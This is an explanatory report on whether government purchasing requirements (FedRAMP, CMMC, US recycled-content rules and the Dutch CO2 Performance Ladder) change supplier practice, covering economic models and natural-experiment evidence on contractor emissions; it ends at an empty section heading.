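# Do government purchasing requirements change supplier practice? Evidence from cloud security, defense cybersecurity and green procurement

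## How the three purchasing requirements work

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, services and building works by governments. Governments use it mainly to get what they need, but many also use it to change how their suppliers operate. Because sellers want the contract, an agency buying cloud software or a new road can attach terms about data security or carbon emissions.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies this idea to the security of cloud services that US agencies use. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies it to companies that hold sensitive information for the Pentagon. Green public procurement is a looser group of programs in which governments require or reward lower environmental harm when they buy. It includes a US program for products with recycled content and the CO2 Performance Ladder, a certificate used in the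 Netherlands.

### Choices behind any such requirement

A *purchase condition* is a requirement, beyond delivering the goods, that a supplier must meet to win or keep a government contract. A bidder that fails it is rejected, however low its price. An *award criterion* gives a bidder that meets it points or a price advantage, but a bidder that doesn't can still win by being cheaper or better on something else. The same standard can be used either way. *The Innovation Impact of CO2PL-Based Public Procurement* (Ryu, Schotanus and Titl, 2026) reports that European buyers have used ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, both as a qualification requirement and as supporting evidence for award criteria.

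Someone must also confirm that the supplier meets the requirement. Under *self-attestation*, the supplier signs a statement that it does. Under *third-party assessment*, an accredited outside firm inspects the supplier, usually at the supplier's expense. Some programs mix the two. In FedRAMP's "Tailored" set of security measures for certain low-risk software, for example, assessors tested 66 measures and the supplier attested to the other 90 (FedRAMP, *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*). Any form of proof can lead to *paper compliance*, where documents or scores indicate that a requirement is met but the actual practice is missing or weaker. For example, a firm might have a written policy for closing departed employees' accounts but leave the accounts open.

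The timing of proof also matters. If the buyer requires proof before it awards the contract, suppliers have to spend money on compliance without knowing whether they will win, and the buyer chooses among firms that already comply. If those firms complied long before the government asked, the contract produces a *selection effect*, in which the government picks compliant firms without changing any firm's practice. If the buyer accepts proof after the award, a firm can promise to comply and do the work once it has the revenue, but the buyer then needs a way to penalize firms that break the promise.

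On large contracts, a requirement can also bind companies that have never dealt with the government directly, such as a machine shop that receives drawings from the main contractor. Through *flow-down*, the main contractor passes a requirement to its subcontractors, normally by writing the same clause into their contracts.

### FedRAMP: from security controls to reuse

FedRAMP began with a December 8, 2011 memorandum from the federal Chief Information Officer, according to *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024) by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022. The statute, quoted in FedRAMP's *Timeline*, calls it a "standardized, reusable approach to security assessment and authorization" for cloud services that process unclassified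 information. Reuse matters because many agencies buy the same cloud products, and without a shared file of evidence, each agency would have to examine them from scratch.

Suppose a federal agency wants to use a company's online case-management software. On the older of FedRAMP's two routes, now called Rev5, the company starts with a list of security controls, which are individual safeguards such as a limit on failed logon attempts or a rule for remote access. The controls come from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains, and "Rev5" refers to its fifth revision. More controls apply when a breach could do more harm. Before FedRAMP rewrote its rules in 2026, the list had 156 controls for low-impact services, 323 for moderate and 410 for high. The company puts the controls in place and writes a security plan describing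 how it has met each one.

The company also needs a sponsor, a federal agency that will authorize the service for its own use first. FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization* describes how the company formalizes this partnership with a request letter and a breakdown of the work ahead. Once the agency confirms, FedRAMP lists the product as "In Process" on its public marketplace. Before this point, many companies could have an outside assessor check whether their service was capable of meeting federal requirements. FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization Path* called this step optional but highly recommended. FedRAMP stopped accepting these readiness submissions after July 28, 2026.

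Next, in the full assessment, an accredited third-party assessment organization (3PAO) tests whether the controls work as the company described. It validates the company's vulnerability scans and runs penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. According to FedRAMP's older guidance, the 3PAO records its findings in a security assessment report.

The agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If it does, it signs an authorization to operate (ATO) and sends the signed letter to FedRAMP, where staff review the company's package before granting the government-wide listing. FedRAMP (2026) also limits how old the evidence may be. The company must have checked its package within the previous seven days, and the outside assessment must be no more than three months old. If the assessment is older than that but no more than nine months old, an assessor can update it by reviewing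 only what has changed. The rules on evidence age become mandatory for Rev5 applicants on January 1, 2027.

A second agency that wants the same software does not have to commission a new assessment, because the law requires agencies to presume that the assessment in the package is adequate for their own use at or below the impact level it covers. Federal News Network's *OMB’s new FedRAMP policy takes aim at the pain points* quotes the OMB memo on this "presumption of adequacy" and connects it to the program's original slogan of authorizing once and using many times. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the 2026 rules, supported the presumption by requiring agencies to notify FedRAMP when they ask a certified supplier for more material than FedRAMP requires.

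The second agency still has to make its own decision. The sponsor accepts risk only for its own use of the service, and FedRAMP's guidance for sponsors states that a sponsor is not a government-wide authorizing official. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that the program changed its terms because many people, in government and outside it, took a "FedRAMP authorization" for a blanket acceptance of risk across the federal government. The program now uses "FedRAMP certification" and keeps "authorization to operate" for the individual agency's decision. "Certification" in the newer documents therefore means the same thing as "authorization" when that word refers to FedRAMP's own finding that a service is secure enough for federal use.

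Certification brings continuing duties, such as finding and fixing vulnerabilities and reporting to agency customers. A supplier that neglects them loses its certification.

### What FedRAMP 20x changes

The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, announced a second route called 20x in March 2025. Its most visible change is that the company in the example could apply to FedRAMP directly, without first finding an agency to sponsor it. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path* calls this a Program Certification, while a sponsored supplier receives an Agency Certification. According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Type*, 20x is meant for services that run on infrastructure or platforms FedRAMP has already certified, and Rev5 remains the only option for providers that run their own infrastructure.

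The evidence also changes. Instead of writing a narrative for each of hundreds of controls, a 20x supplier works from FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), a list of 46 statements about the state of the service, grouped under ten themes. Five have both an optional and a binding version. Some indicators are narrow and technical, such as one that calls for passwordless login where feasible and otherwise for strong passwords with a phishing-resistant second factor. Others concern management, such as one that calls for a continuing review of whether the supplier's security spending is effective. Every indicator except the one on executive support for security maps to controls in the NIST catalogue, so the subject matter is largely the same.

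Much of the checking falls to software. A supplier could, for instance, run a script that looks at every user account each hour and reports any that lacks a second factor. The result is a running record, where a traditional assessment gives a description of the system as it stood when the assessor visited. FedRAMP sorts services into four classes, A to D, and asks for more automated checks as the class rises:

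| Class | Nearest older level | Automated checks per indicator | Outside assessment at application | Opening of the 20x route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | Optional | Optional | August 3, 2026 |
| B | Low | At least one, recommended | Mandatory | August 31, 2026 |
| C | Moderate | At least two, mandatory | Mandatory | August 31, 2026 |
| D | High | At least four, mandatory | Mandatory | Planned for 2027 |

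FedRAMP 20x no longer requires a sponsor, but it still requires an outside assessor for every class except the lowest, Class A. Class A applicants can skip the FedRAMP assessment because they must have come through another recognized process in the previous twelve months, such as a SOC 2 Type II audit, a common commercial review of a company's security practices over a period of time. They must also address seven of the security indicators.

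FedRAMP piloted this arrangement before opening it to everyone. In the first pilot, in 2025, it asked applicants for a completed outside assessment that marked each indicator true, false or partial, in a form readable by both people and machines. A second pilot ran from November 18, 2025 to the end of March 2026 and extended the method to the moderate level. FedRAMP limited that round to suppliers that had passed the first pilot, AI services it had prioritized, and a few kinds of tool it considered critical (FedRAMP, 2026).

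Both routes were open in late 2026 under a single rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced on June 25 that 20x was no longer just a pilot, and the new rules have governed first-time 20x applications since July 4. The rules become mandatory for most Rev5 suppliers on January 1, 2027, with grace periods for some duties. New Rev5 applications end on June 11, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*. Existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least December 31, 2028.

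Under a temporary exception, companies can also apply for Class B or C without an agency sponsor if, between January 2025 and March 2026, they lost their sponsor after starting the Rev5 process or reached a readiness assessment.

The full version of 20x is very new. The AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification around the start of November 2026 (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). Nearly 100 other products had begun the process by then. For Class D, FedRAMP (2026) had published only proposed pilot requirements, on October 15.

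### CMMC: checking requirements that already applied

CMMC applies to the supplier's own computers, unlike FedRAMP, which covers cloud services that agencies will put their data into. A defense contractor may be selling brackets or engine repairs, but the government wants to protect the information the contractor needs to do the job.

The program distinguishes two kinds of information. Federal contract information, or FCI, is information that the government provides or a contractor generates under a contract and that is not meant for public release. A delivery schedule could be FCI, but simple transactional details, such as those needed to process a payment, are excluded. Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is more sensitive, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to restrict how people handle it. Technical drawings of a weapon component are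 a typical example. A machine shop that sees only the schedule has lighter duties than one that receives the drawings.

Those duties are older than CMMC. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), dates them to 2016. Since then, the federal government has required every company that holds FCI to apply 15 security requirements, and the Defense Department has required contractors that hold CUI to apply 110. The 15 are basic precautions, such as limiting access to authorized users and wiping storage media before disposal. The 110 include more demanding measures, such as multifactor authentication, audit logs and plans for responding to an intrusion.

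The department lacked a reliable way to check whether contractors did any of this. In 2019 its Inspector General reported that companies did not consistently implement the requirements for CUI. In response, the department created CMMC in 2020, which for most contractors added verification but no new security requirements. After complaints about the program's complexity and the burden of outside assessments, the department announced a simpler framework with three levels in November 2021 and put the final program rule in place in October 2024.

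Level 1 is for contracts that involve FCI. Each year, the company assesses itself against the 15 requirements and affirms that it complies.

Level 2 applies to contracts that involve CUI and covers the 110 requirements. For some CUI, the company may assess itself every three years. According to GAO, if the CUI is defense related, the company must instead have an accredited outside firm, called a CMMC third-party assessment organization (C3PAO), assess it every three years. Either way, the company must affirm its compliance annually between assessments.

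Level 3 is for critical CUI, the kind that well-resourced foreign intelligence services are most likely to pursue. The company must meet the 110 requirements plus 24 more, which the department chose from 35 in a separate NIST publication on advanced threats. The additional requirements include hunting for intruders who are already inside the network. Assessors from the government's own Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) inspect the company every three years. DIBCAC also examines the systems of firms that want to become C3PAOs. The Cyber AB, a private body under contract to the department, accredits those firms.

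The 110 requirements come from NIST Special Publication 800-171. The Department of War's (formerly the Defense Department's) *About CMMC* specifies Revision 2. NIST published Revision 3 in 2024, which reorganizes the requirements and changes their number, and some commentary mistakenly names it as the CMMC standard.

After the buying program decides how sensitive the information will be, a contracting officer puts the required CMMC level in the call for bids. The bidder must prove that it holds that level before the department awards the contract. At Level 2, a company that falls short on certain requirements can still qualify with a conditional status, but it must list the gaps in a plan and close them within 180 days. Level 1 allows no such plan. A company that assesses itself enters the results in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System.

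Subcontractors that receive FCI or CUI also need their own CMMC level, so the program can cover a company several tiers down the supply chain that has no contract with the Pentagon.

The department planned to bring all this in over 36 months, in four phases a year apart:

- **Phase 1**, from November 10, 2025, put self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 into new contracts.
- **Phase 2**, due on November 10, 2026, was to add assessments by C3PAOs at Level 2.
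- **Phase 3**, due a year later, was to add the government's Level 3 assessments.
- **Phase 4**, due in November 2028, was to extend the program to all applicable contracts, including option periods on contracts awarded earlier.

Only Phase 1 has taken effect, because the department suspended Phase 2 in July 2026. Contractors must still protect CUI, and the department continues to rely on self-assessments and some government-led inspections.

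### Green procurement: three ways to favor a cleaner supplier

No single body runs green procurement, and its programs differ in what they measure. The US recycled-content program, which measures the product, is based on section 6002 of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976. Under that section, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designates items that can contain recovered material, including printing paper, re-refined motor oil and traffic cones, and recommends how much they should contain. An agency that spends more than $10,000 a year on a designated item must buy it with the highest percentage of recovered material practicable.

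That legal duty falls on the buyer. A supplier needs only one product that meets the specification, and does not have to obtain a certificate or change the rest of its business. It certifies that the product will contain at least the percentage the contract calls for, and on larger contracts it also estimates the actual share. An agency can buy a conventional product if the recycled one is unreasonably expensive, does not perform well enough or is not available in reasonable time. The statute also covers state and local agencies that spend federal money on designated items.

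European Union law gives buyers more discretion over how to favor greener goods. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a public buyer may make an environmental requirement a condition in its specifications or count environmental quality among its award criteria. For example, a city buying office furniture could give 70 points for price and 30 for the share of recycled material. A bidder with no recycled material could still win if its price were low enough. The buyer must disclose the criteria, and normally their weights, in advance. The criteria must also relate to what it is buying, so a furniture maker could not earn points for planting trees unconnected with the furniture.

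The CO2 Performance Ladder, a Dutch version of the award criterion, mainly assesses the company. The railway infrastructure manager ProRail introduced it in 2009, and an independent foundation, SKAO, now runs it. A firm on the Ladder must measure its carbon emissions, set reduction targets, report on progress and work with others in its supply chain. An outside certification body checks this and issues a certificate at a particular level, valid for three years. The Ladder had five levels for most of its history, but the 2025 edition has three.

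A higher certificate level earns a larger advantage in a bid. Often the buyer reduces the bidder's price for comparison only. Suppose one builder bids €10.0 million and holds a certificate level that earns a 4 percent reduction, while a rival without a certificate bids €9.8 million. The buyer compares €9.6 million with €9.8 million, so the certified firm wins and is paid the full €10.0 million. The public pays €200,000 more than the cheapest offer to reward the certificate. The rival could have won by bidding below €9.6 million.

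Ryu and colleagues note that tender documents commonly allow a bidder to commit to a Ladder level when it wins the contract and demonstrate compliance within one to two years, during the first part of the work. A firm may therefore join the Ladder because of a contract it already has. Some suppliers submit a declaration for the individual project instead of getting company-wide certification. Buyers also use the Ladder in services and supply contracts, but it is most common in construction and infrastructure.

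The table compares the programs on four points. The two green programs have separate rows because they share little beyond their purpose. The CMMC row describes the full design, including the parts that are on hold.

| Program | Standard | Proof | Timing | Penalty for falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | NIST SP 800-53 controls (Rev5) or 46 key security indicators (20x) | Outside assessment, optional for Class A; then an agency's signed authorization (Rev5) or direct review by FedRAMP with automated checks (20x) | Before certification, then continuously | No certification, or loss of it; a public "In Remediation" status on the marketplace |
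| CMMC | 15 requirements (Level 1), 110 (Level 2) or 110 plus 24 (Level 3) | Self-assessment at Level 1 and for some of Level 2; accredited firm for the rest of Level 2; government assessors at Level 3 | By contract award, then every year or every three years, with annual affirmations | No award; status lapses without the annual affirmation; possible fraud liability for a false one |
| US recycled content | EPA's recommended content for each designated product | Supplier's own certification | With the offer | Product does not qualify unless an exception applies; possible liability for a false certification |
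| CO2 Performance Ladder | Company-wide carbon management at a stated level | Certificate from an outside body, or a project declaration | Often one to two years after award | No advantage in the bid; for a broken promise, whatever sanction the contract contains |

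## Economic models of what a purchase condition does to suppliers

A supplier that dislikes a purchase condition can sell to someone else, which isn't an option with a tax or a law that covers the whole market. Economic models of purchase conditions therefore start from each supplier's choice and add up the effects. Four outcomes are possible, and all of them can occur at once in the same market. Some suppliers change how they work in order to qualify. Others already qualify, and the government selects them. The government may also buy compliant goods that private buyers would otherwise have bought, leaving total sales of those goods unchanged. And some suppliers give up government business.

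### When a supplier will comply

A firm complies when the profit it expects from covered contracts exceeds the cost of complying. For a purchase condition, this participation rule is

p × V > C

where V is the profit on the contracts that carry the condition, before compliance costs, p is the firm's chance of winning them once it complies, and C is what the firm still has to spend to meet the standard. Any benefit outside government work, such as lower energy bills or private customers who want the same certificate, goes on the left-hand side too.

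A firm can win without meeting an award criterion, so its incentive to comply depends only on how much complying improves its chances. Suppose a builder has a 30 percent chance of winning without a certificate and a 40 percent chance with one. The certificate is then worth 10 percent of V. If the buyer made the certificate a purchase condition, the builder would have no chance without it, so the certificate would be worth at least 40 percent of V. A purchase condition therefore gives firms a stronger incentive to comply, but it also excludes every firm that still does not.

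Whether compliance is worthwhile also depends on when a firm must prove it. A firm that can do so after the award needs only V > C, but if it must certify beforehand and has a one-in-four chance of winning, it needs V > 4C.

Part of C is usually fixed, meaning it doesn't depend on how much the firm sells. A company needs a security plan whether it has one covered contract or fifty. Suppose the fixed cost equals 1 percent of a large contractor's covered sales, a small firm has one-twentieth of those sales, and both earn 8 percent on their covered sales before this cost. The large contractor complies and keeps seven-eighths of its profit. For the small firm, the same cost is 20 percent of covered sales, so it would lose money by complying even if it were certain to win. A cost that rises in proportion to sales, such as a more expensive raw material, would not put the small firm at this disadvantage.

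Danilina and Trionfetti's *Carrot and Stick* models a whole economy in which firms have fixed costs. Firms differ in productivity, green technology has higher fixed and running costs than conventional technology, and the government reserves a share of its purchases for green products. Only the most productive firms switch, because they sell enough to cover the extra fixed cost. In the model's simulations, a quarter of each firm's revenue is left for fixed costs and profit, so switching pays only if it adds revenue of at least four times the extra fixed cost. As the government reserves a larger share, more firms switch, and tougher competition drives the least productive conventional firms out of the market. The model assumes that private consumers don't care whether a product is green, which rules out any change in their tastes.

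The participation rule is hard to refute outright because outsiders can't see expected profit, and an unseen benefit can explain almost any decision. But the rule does imply that among firms with similar compliance costs, those with more covered sales should comply more often. It would be evidence against the rule if firms with hardly any government revenue complied as often as firms that depend on it. Similarly, it would be evidence against the fixed-cost model if small firms took up an expensive certificate as readily as large ones.

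### How strict the standard has to be

A firm that already meets the standard has a C of zero, so a lax standard mostly produces a selection effect. Lundberg, Marklund and Strömbäck (2015) focus their theoretical analysis on whether polluting firms choose to adapt, and conclude that a green requirement must go beyond those firms' current technology. A Swedish research brief, SNS's *Public procurement as an environmental policy instrument of control*, gives a minimum test: the requirement must be tougher than existing law, and at least one supplier must adjust to it.

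A stricter standard, however, also drives more suppliers away. Suppose that nine of ten suppliers already meet a standard. At most one can change. If only one meets it, up to nine could change, but complying might cost six of them more than the profit they expect, so three change and six leave. The government then has four possible bidders instead of ten, so it may well pay more, and the six that left can keep selling the same goods to private customers. Lundberg and colleagues find that green procurement has limited potential as an environmental policy and can even be counterproductive.

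CMMC mostly verifies older requirements, so a contractor that had kept its promise to meet them would face little more than the cost of the assessment. The program would select that contractor without changing its practice. Any large change in practice would have to come from contractors that had not been meeting the requirements.

To tell whether green contracts change suppliers or go to firms that were already greener, researchers need to know what the winners were like before they won. *The Greener, the Better* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida, 2024) examines this for US contractors. If the government merely selects greener firms, winners should already be cleaner than other firms before their first green contract, and the contract should not reduce their emissions. If winners were no cleaner than other firms beforehand and then improved, that would be evidence against selection.

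### Crowding out private buyers

Even when every government purchase meets the standard, the total supply of compliant goods may not grow. *Buying Green* (Marron 1997) makes this argument about environmental purchasing. If each additional green unit costs more to produce than the last, government demand raises the price and some private buyers buy fewer green goods, an effect called *crowding out*.

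Suppose a market sells 100 units a year, 30 of them green. The government buys 20 conventional units, and private buyers take the other 80, including all the green ones. The government then decides to buy only green units.

| Case | Green units bought by government | Green units bought privately | Total green units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Government switches 20 units; green output is fixed | 20 | 10 | 30 |
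| Government switches 20 units; higher prices draw out 8 more | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Government needs 50 green units | 50 | 0 or more | At least 50 |

If producers can't make more green units, the 20 that the government buys are all units that private buyers would have bought, and those buyers switch to the conventional goods the government no longer wants. An agency could truthfully report that its purchases had gone from 0 to 100 percent green, although the market as a whole had not changed. If higher prices lead producers to make 8 more green units, green output rises by 8, not 20. But if the government needs 50 green units, output must rise by at least 20, because diverting every green unit from private buyers would supply only 30.

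The gain of 8 depends on how producers and private buyers respond to the price. Suppose each $1 increase leads producers to supply 2 more green units and private buyers to buy 3 fewer. The price must then rise by $4 to provide the government's 20 units, with 8 coming from new production and 12 from private buyers. In general, if a $1 increase adds s units of supply and removes d units of private demand, new output makes up s / (s + d) of the government's purchase, or two-fifths here. Crowding out is worst when producers barely respond to price, or when private buyers think a conventional product is nearly as good.

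Marron also found that green purchasing can increase environmental harm, because it can change total production as well as the green share. Suppose each conventional good causes 10 units of pollution and each green good causes 6. The original market causes 880 units of pollution. If the policy leads to sales of 38 green goods and 62 conventional ones, pollution falls to 848. But once the government stops buying conventional goods, their price may fall, and private buyers may buy more of them. If conventional sales rise to 67 while green sales stay at 38, pollution is 898, higher than before the policy.

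When larger volumes make green goods cheaper to produce, the effect on private buyers reverses. The government's order lowers the price, so private buyers purchase more. If the government bought 20 units and private purchases rose from 30 to 35, total purchases would rise by 25, to 55. The 5 additional private purchases are a *spillover*, a change outside the government contracts that carry the condition.

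Simcoe and Toffel's *LEED Adopters* describes other ways a purchasing rule might affect private buyers. LEED is a US certification for green buildings. If a city requires it for new public buildings, local architects and builders may learn the standard, making it easier for private developers to use. The city's example may also persuade developers directly. But a sharp cutoff between "green" and "conventional" can cause private demand to bunch just above it. For instance, a buyer who would have chosen paper with 60 percent recycled content might settle for 30 percent if that were enough for the label.

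Under crowding out, private purchases of compliant goods should fall as government purchases rise, so an increase in private purchases would count against it. Simcoe and Toffel also look at neighboring cities, where private developers should certify more buildings if a city's rule lowers builders' costs or sets a persuasive example. Crowding out would not produce that increase. A later version of the study, *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, reports that private adoption rose.

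Chiappinelli and colleagues check whether winning firms sell less to private customers, and find no sign that they do. This is a narrower test, because a winner could keep all its private customers while buying up recycled material that other manufacturers would have used, and its own accounts would show no crowding out.

The crowding-out argument fits physical goods such as recycled paper better than it fits cloud services or weapons parts. A cloud company can usually serve another customer at little extra cost, so an agency's purchase doesn't necessarily take the service away from anyone else. Weapons parts have few private buyers to crowd out. In both cases, the scarcer resource may be the time of security specialists and outside assessors.

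### Effort moves toward what the buyer measures

The models so far treat compliance as all or nothing, but a standard usually covers only part of what the buyer cares about. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study what happens when someone has several tasks and only some are easy to measure. One of their examples is paying teachers for their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills on the test.

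Their simplest proof concerns a home remodeling job. The contractor divides working hours between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't. An hour takes the same effort on either task. Without a bonus, the contractor is still willing to do a certain amount of work and to divide it as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on punctuality earns more than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor works only on punctuality. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the best contract is a fixed payment with no bonus.

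Tasks don't always compete this completely. In a more general version of the model, whether the buyer should reward the measured task depends on the sign of

B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the buyer of another hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured task, and k is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. Noise in the measurement, or a supplier's dislike of risk, makes the best reward smaller but doesn't change its sign.

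Suppose a security team documents its safeguards, which an assessor can check, and watches for intruders, which is harder to score. An hour of documentation is worth 1 to the buyer and an hour of watching is worth 3. If each hour of documentation displaces an hour of watching, the buyer's net gain is 1 − 3 = −2, and the buyer does better not to reward documentation. If it displaces only a fifth of an hour, the net gain is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and a modest reward makes sense. The two tasks can also help each other. For example, a complete inventory of the company's computers makes intruders easier to spot. If each hour of documentation leads the team to do an extra half hour of watching, the net gain is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which is more than the documentation alone is worth and justifies a larger reward.

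The model fits purchase conditions only roughly, because its reward rises steadily with measured performance, while a purchase condition has a pass mark. This gives a firm just below the mark a strong incentive to improve but gives a firm above it none. Better measurement helps only with the tasks it covers. An automated check of login settings, for example, can't measure how quickly staff would notice an intruder using a valid account.

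If firms shift effort away from unmeasured work, those that raise their scores should do no better, and possibly worse, on security that the standard doesn't cover. If newly certified firms also got better at stopping surprise break-in tests that were not part of their assessment, that would count against the prediction and suggest that work on one kind of task helps with the other.

### Assessors who depend on the firms they assess

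Measured work can also go wrong if the person measuring it has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in many markets the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and receives the report. A strict auditor risks losing the client. Roughly, an auditor gains by shading a report when the fees it would otherwise lose exceed the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss that follows, so even the threat of a large loss does little if nobody checks the reports.

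Duflo and colleagues tested this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already had strict rules on paper. It could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But auditors and people at the plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the pollution readings.

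The researchers chose half the plants at random. For two years, they randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

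Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new system made such false reports 80 percent less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

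The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from central payment and how much from random assignment or repeat measurements. FedRAMP and CMMC suppliers also hire their own outside assessors, but those assessors may have more to lose than the auditors in the experiment. An assessor with many clients and a valuable accreditation might risk more by passing one bad supplier than by losing that supplier's fee. Leniency in these programs is therefore a prediction, which repeat inspections could test. If government inspectors rechecked a random sample of suppliers and found the same gaps that the paid assessors had reported, that would be evidence against leniency.

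## Natural experiments on green purchasing

A firm that wins a green contract and then cuts its emissions might have cut them anyway. US greenhouse gas emissions have been falling since 2006, so many contractors would look cleaner a few years after a win whatever the contract required. To measure the contract's effect, researchers have to estimate what the same firm would have done without it. Random awards would make this easier, but governments choose the best bid, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides when a firm wins or which firms a new rule covers.

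### Early winners, late winners and firms that never win

Difference-in-differences compares the change in emissions among firms that won a contract with the change among firms that didn't. If winners' emissions fall by 10 units and the other firms' fall by 3, the estimated effect of the contract is a reduction of 7 units. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate depends on the assumption that their emissions would have moved in parallel if nobody had won.

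Firms win their first green contracts in different years. *Staggered difference-in-differences* makes a separate comparison for each year's first-time winners and then averages the results. These invented figures, in tons of emissions per million dollars of assets, show the steps:

| Firms | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First win in 2012 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 90 |
| First win in 2014 | 120 | 119 | 118 | 112 |
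| Never won | 80 | 79 | 78 | 77 |

The last year before the 2012 group's win is 2011. By 2014 that group's emissions had fallen by 10, against 3 for the firms that never won, so the estimated effect in 2014 is −7. For the 2014 group the starting point is 2013, and the effect is −6 − (−1) = −5. If the groups are equally large, the average effect in 2014 is −6. In general, the effect in year t on firms that first won in year g is

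ATT(g, t) = (winners' average change from year g − 1 to year t) − (never-winners' average change over the same years)

where ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", meaning the effect on the firms that actually won.

Older versions of the method also compared late winners with early ones. In the example, the 2012 group improved by another 4 tons in 2014, so comparing the 2014 winners with that group would shrink their estimated gain from 5 tons to 2. The US and Dutch studies discussed here use a newer version, by the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, which leaves out such comparisons.

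Researchers can partly check the parallel-paths assumption by comparing winners and never-winners in the years before the win. In the table, the 2014 group and the never-winners both cut emissions by 1 ton a year until 2013, which is consistent with the assumption. But this check would miss a firm that plans to buy cleaner machinery and bid for green contracts at the same time. Its emissions would fall after the win even if the contract had no effect.

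The method also can't separate the effects of the green requirement from those of the rest of the contract. A firm might spend the revenue from its first green contract on newer, more efficient equipment even if the contract had no environmental terms.

### Emissions of US federal contractors

Chiappinelli and colleagues applied this method to the US recycled-content program. They matched federal contract records from 2007 to 2019 with the accounts and emissions of publicly traded companies. Of the 4,541 matched firms, only 1,023 had usable emissions figures, and 356 of those won at least one green contract.

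After firms won their first green contract, their greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of assets fell by about 5 percent relative to firms that never won one. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from less than 1 percent to about 10 percent. Without an adjustment for differences between sectors, the estimate is 4.5 percent and is not statistically significant. The reduction took about two years to appear and then grew. Most of it came from the firms' own plants and vehicles, not from the electricity they bought.

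Firms that won green contracts were not measurably cleaner per dollar of assets before their first one, which is evidence against a selection effect. Their labor productivity (revenue per employee) rose by about 10 percent, though this took four or five years. Their value added (revenue minus operating expenses) did not clearly change.

The study's best estimate was a 21 percent reduction in total emissions, but the data were consistent with anything from a cut of nearly half to an increase of about 20 percent. The study therefore does not show whether total emissions fell, rose or stayed the same.

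Dividing emissions by assets has a drawback too, because the ratio falls whenever a firm's assets grow faster than its emissions. Winners were larger than other firms before their first green contract, and the gap was already widening, so the authors don't attribute winners' growth to the contracts. The two emissions estimates are also hard to reconcile. If total emissions fell by 21 percent and emissions per dollar of assets fell by 5 percent, assets must have shrunk by about 17 percent, but the study's charts show winners' assets growing. The charts may cover more firms than the estimates do, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on the 21 percent estimate.

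Another reason for doubt is that the contracts seem far too small to change how a whole company operates. Winners received an average of $12.9 million a year from green contracts, about 0.04 percent of their average total revenue of $30.9 billion. But the effect was larger among firms with above-median green revenue, as the participation rule predicts. Those firms cut emissions per dollar of assets by 13 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for the rest.

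Chiappinelli and colleagues suggest that such small contracts could matter by raising research spending. Winners spent a larger share of revenue on research and development after their first green contract. Firms that spend more on research also tend to emit less per dollar of assets, but this is only a correlation. Spending on environmental protection, which fewer firms report, did not measurably rise.

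It is also unclear how green these contracts were. The researchers counted a contract as green if the federal database flagged it as buying a product on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. The flag identifies a product category, and the researchers did not measure how much recycled material the government received. Agencies recorded exceptions for only 0.4 percent of contracts for listed items, which could mean that nearly all the products met the standard or that officials rarely filled in the exception field. The EPA also chooses products partly because recycled versions are already on the market, so some winning suppliers may not have had to change anything.

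If the flag often marks ordinary purchases, the study may partly be measuring the effect of becoming a government supplier. A separate paper, *Government Procurement and Corporate Environmental Policies*, finds that government contractors in general have significantly lower toxic pollution, which it attributes to stronger internal oversight and more investment in pollution control. When Chiappinelli and colleagues compare green winners with firms that won only conventional federal contracts, they get similar results, so government revenue alone is less likely to explain the 5 percent.

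The figures above come from the 2024 version of the paper. A 2025 version adds Vítězslav Titl as an author. In its abstract, Chiappinelli and colleagues still report lower emissions relative to firm size, higher productivity and no evidence of selection or crowding out, but they no longer say that the effects persist in the long run or that research spending is a key mechanism.

### New products at German firms

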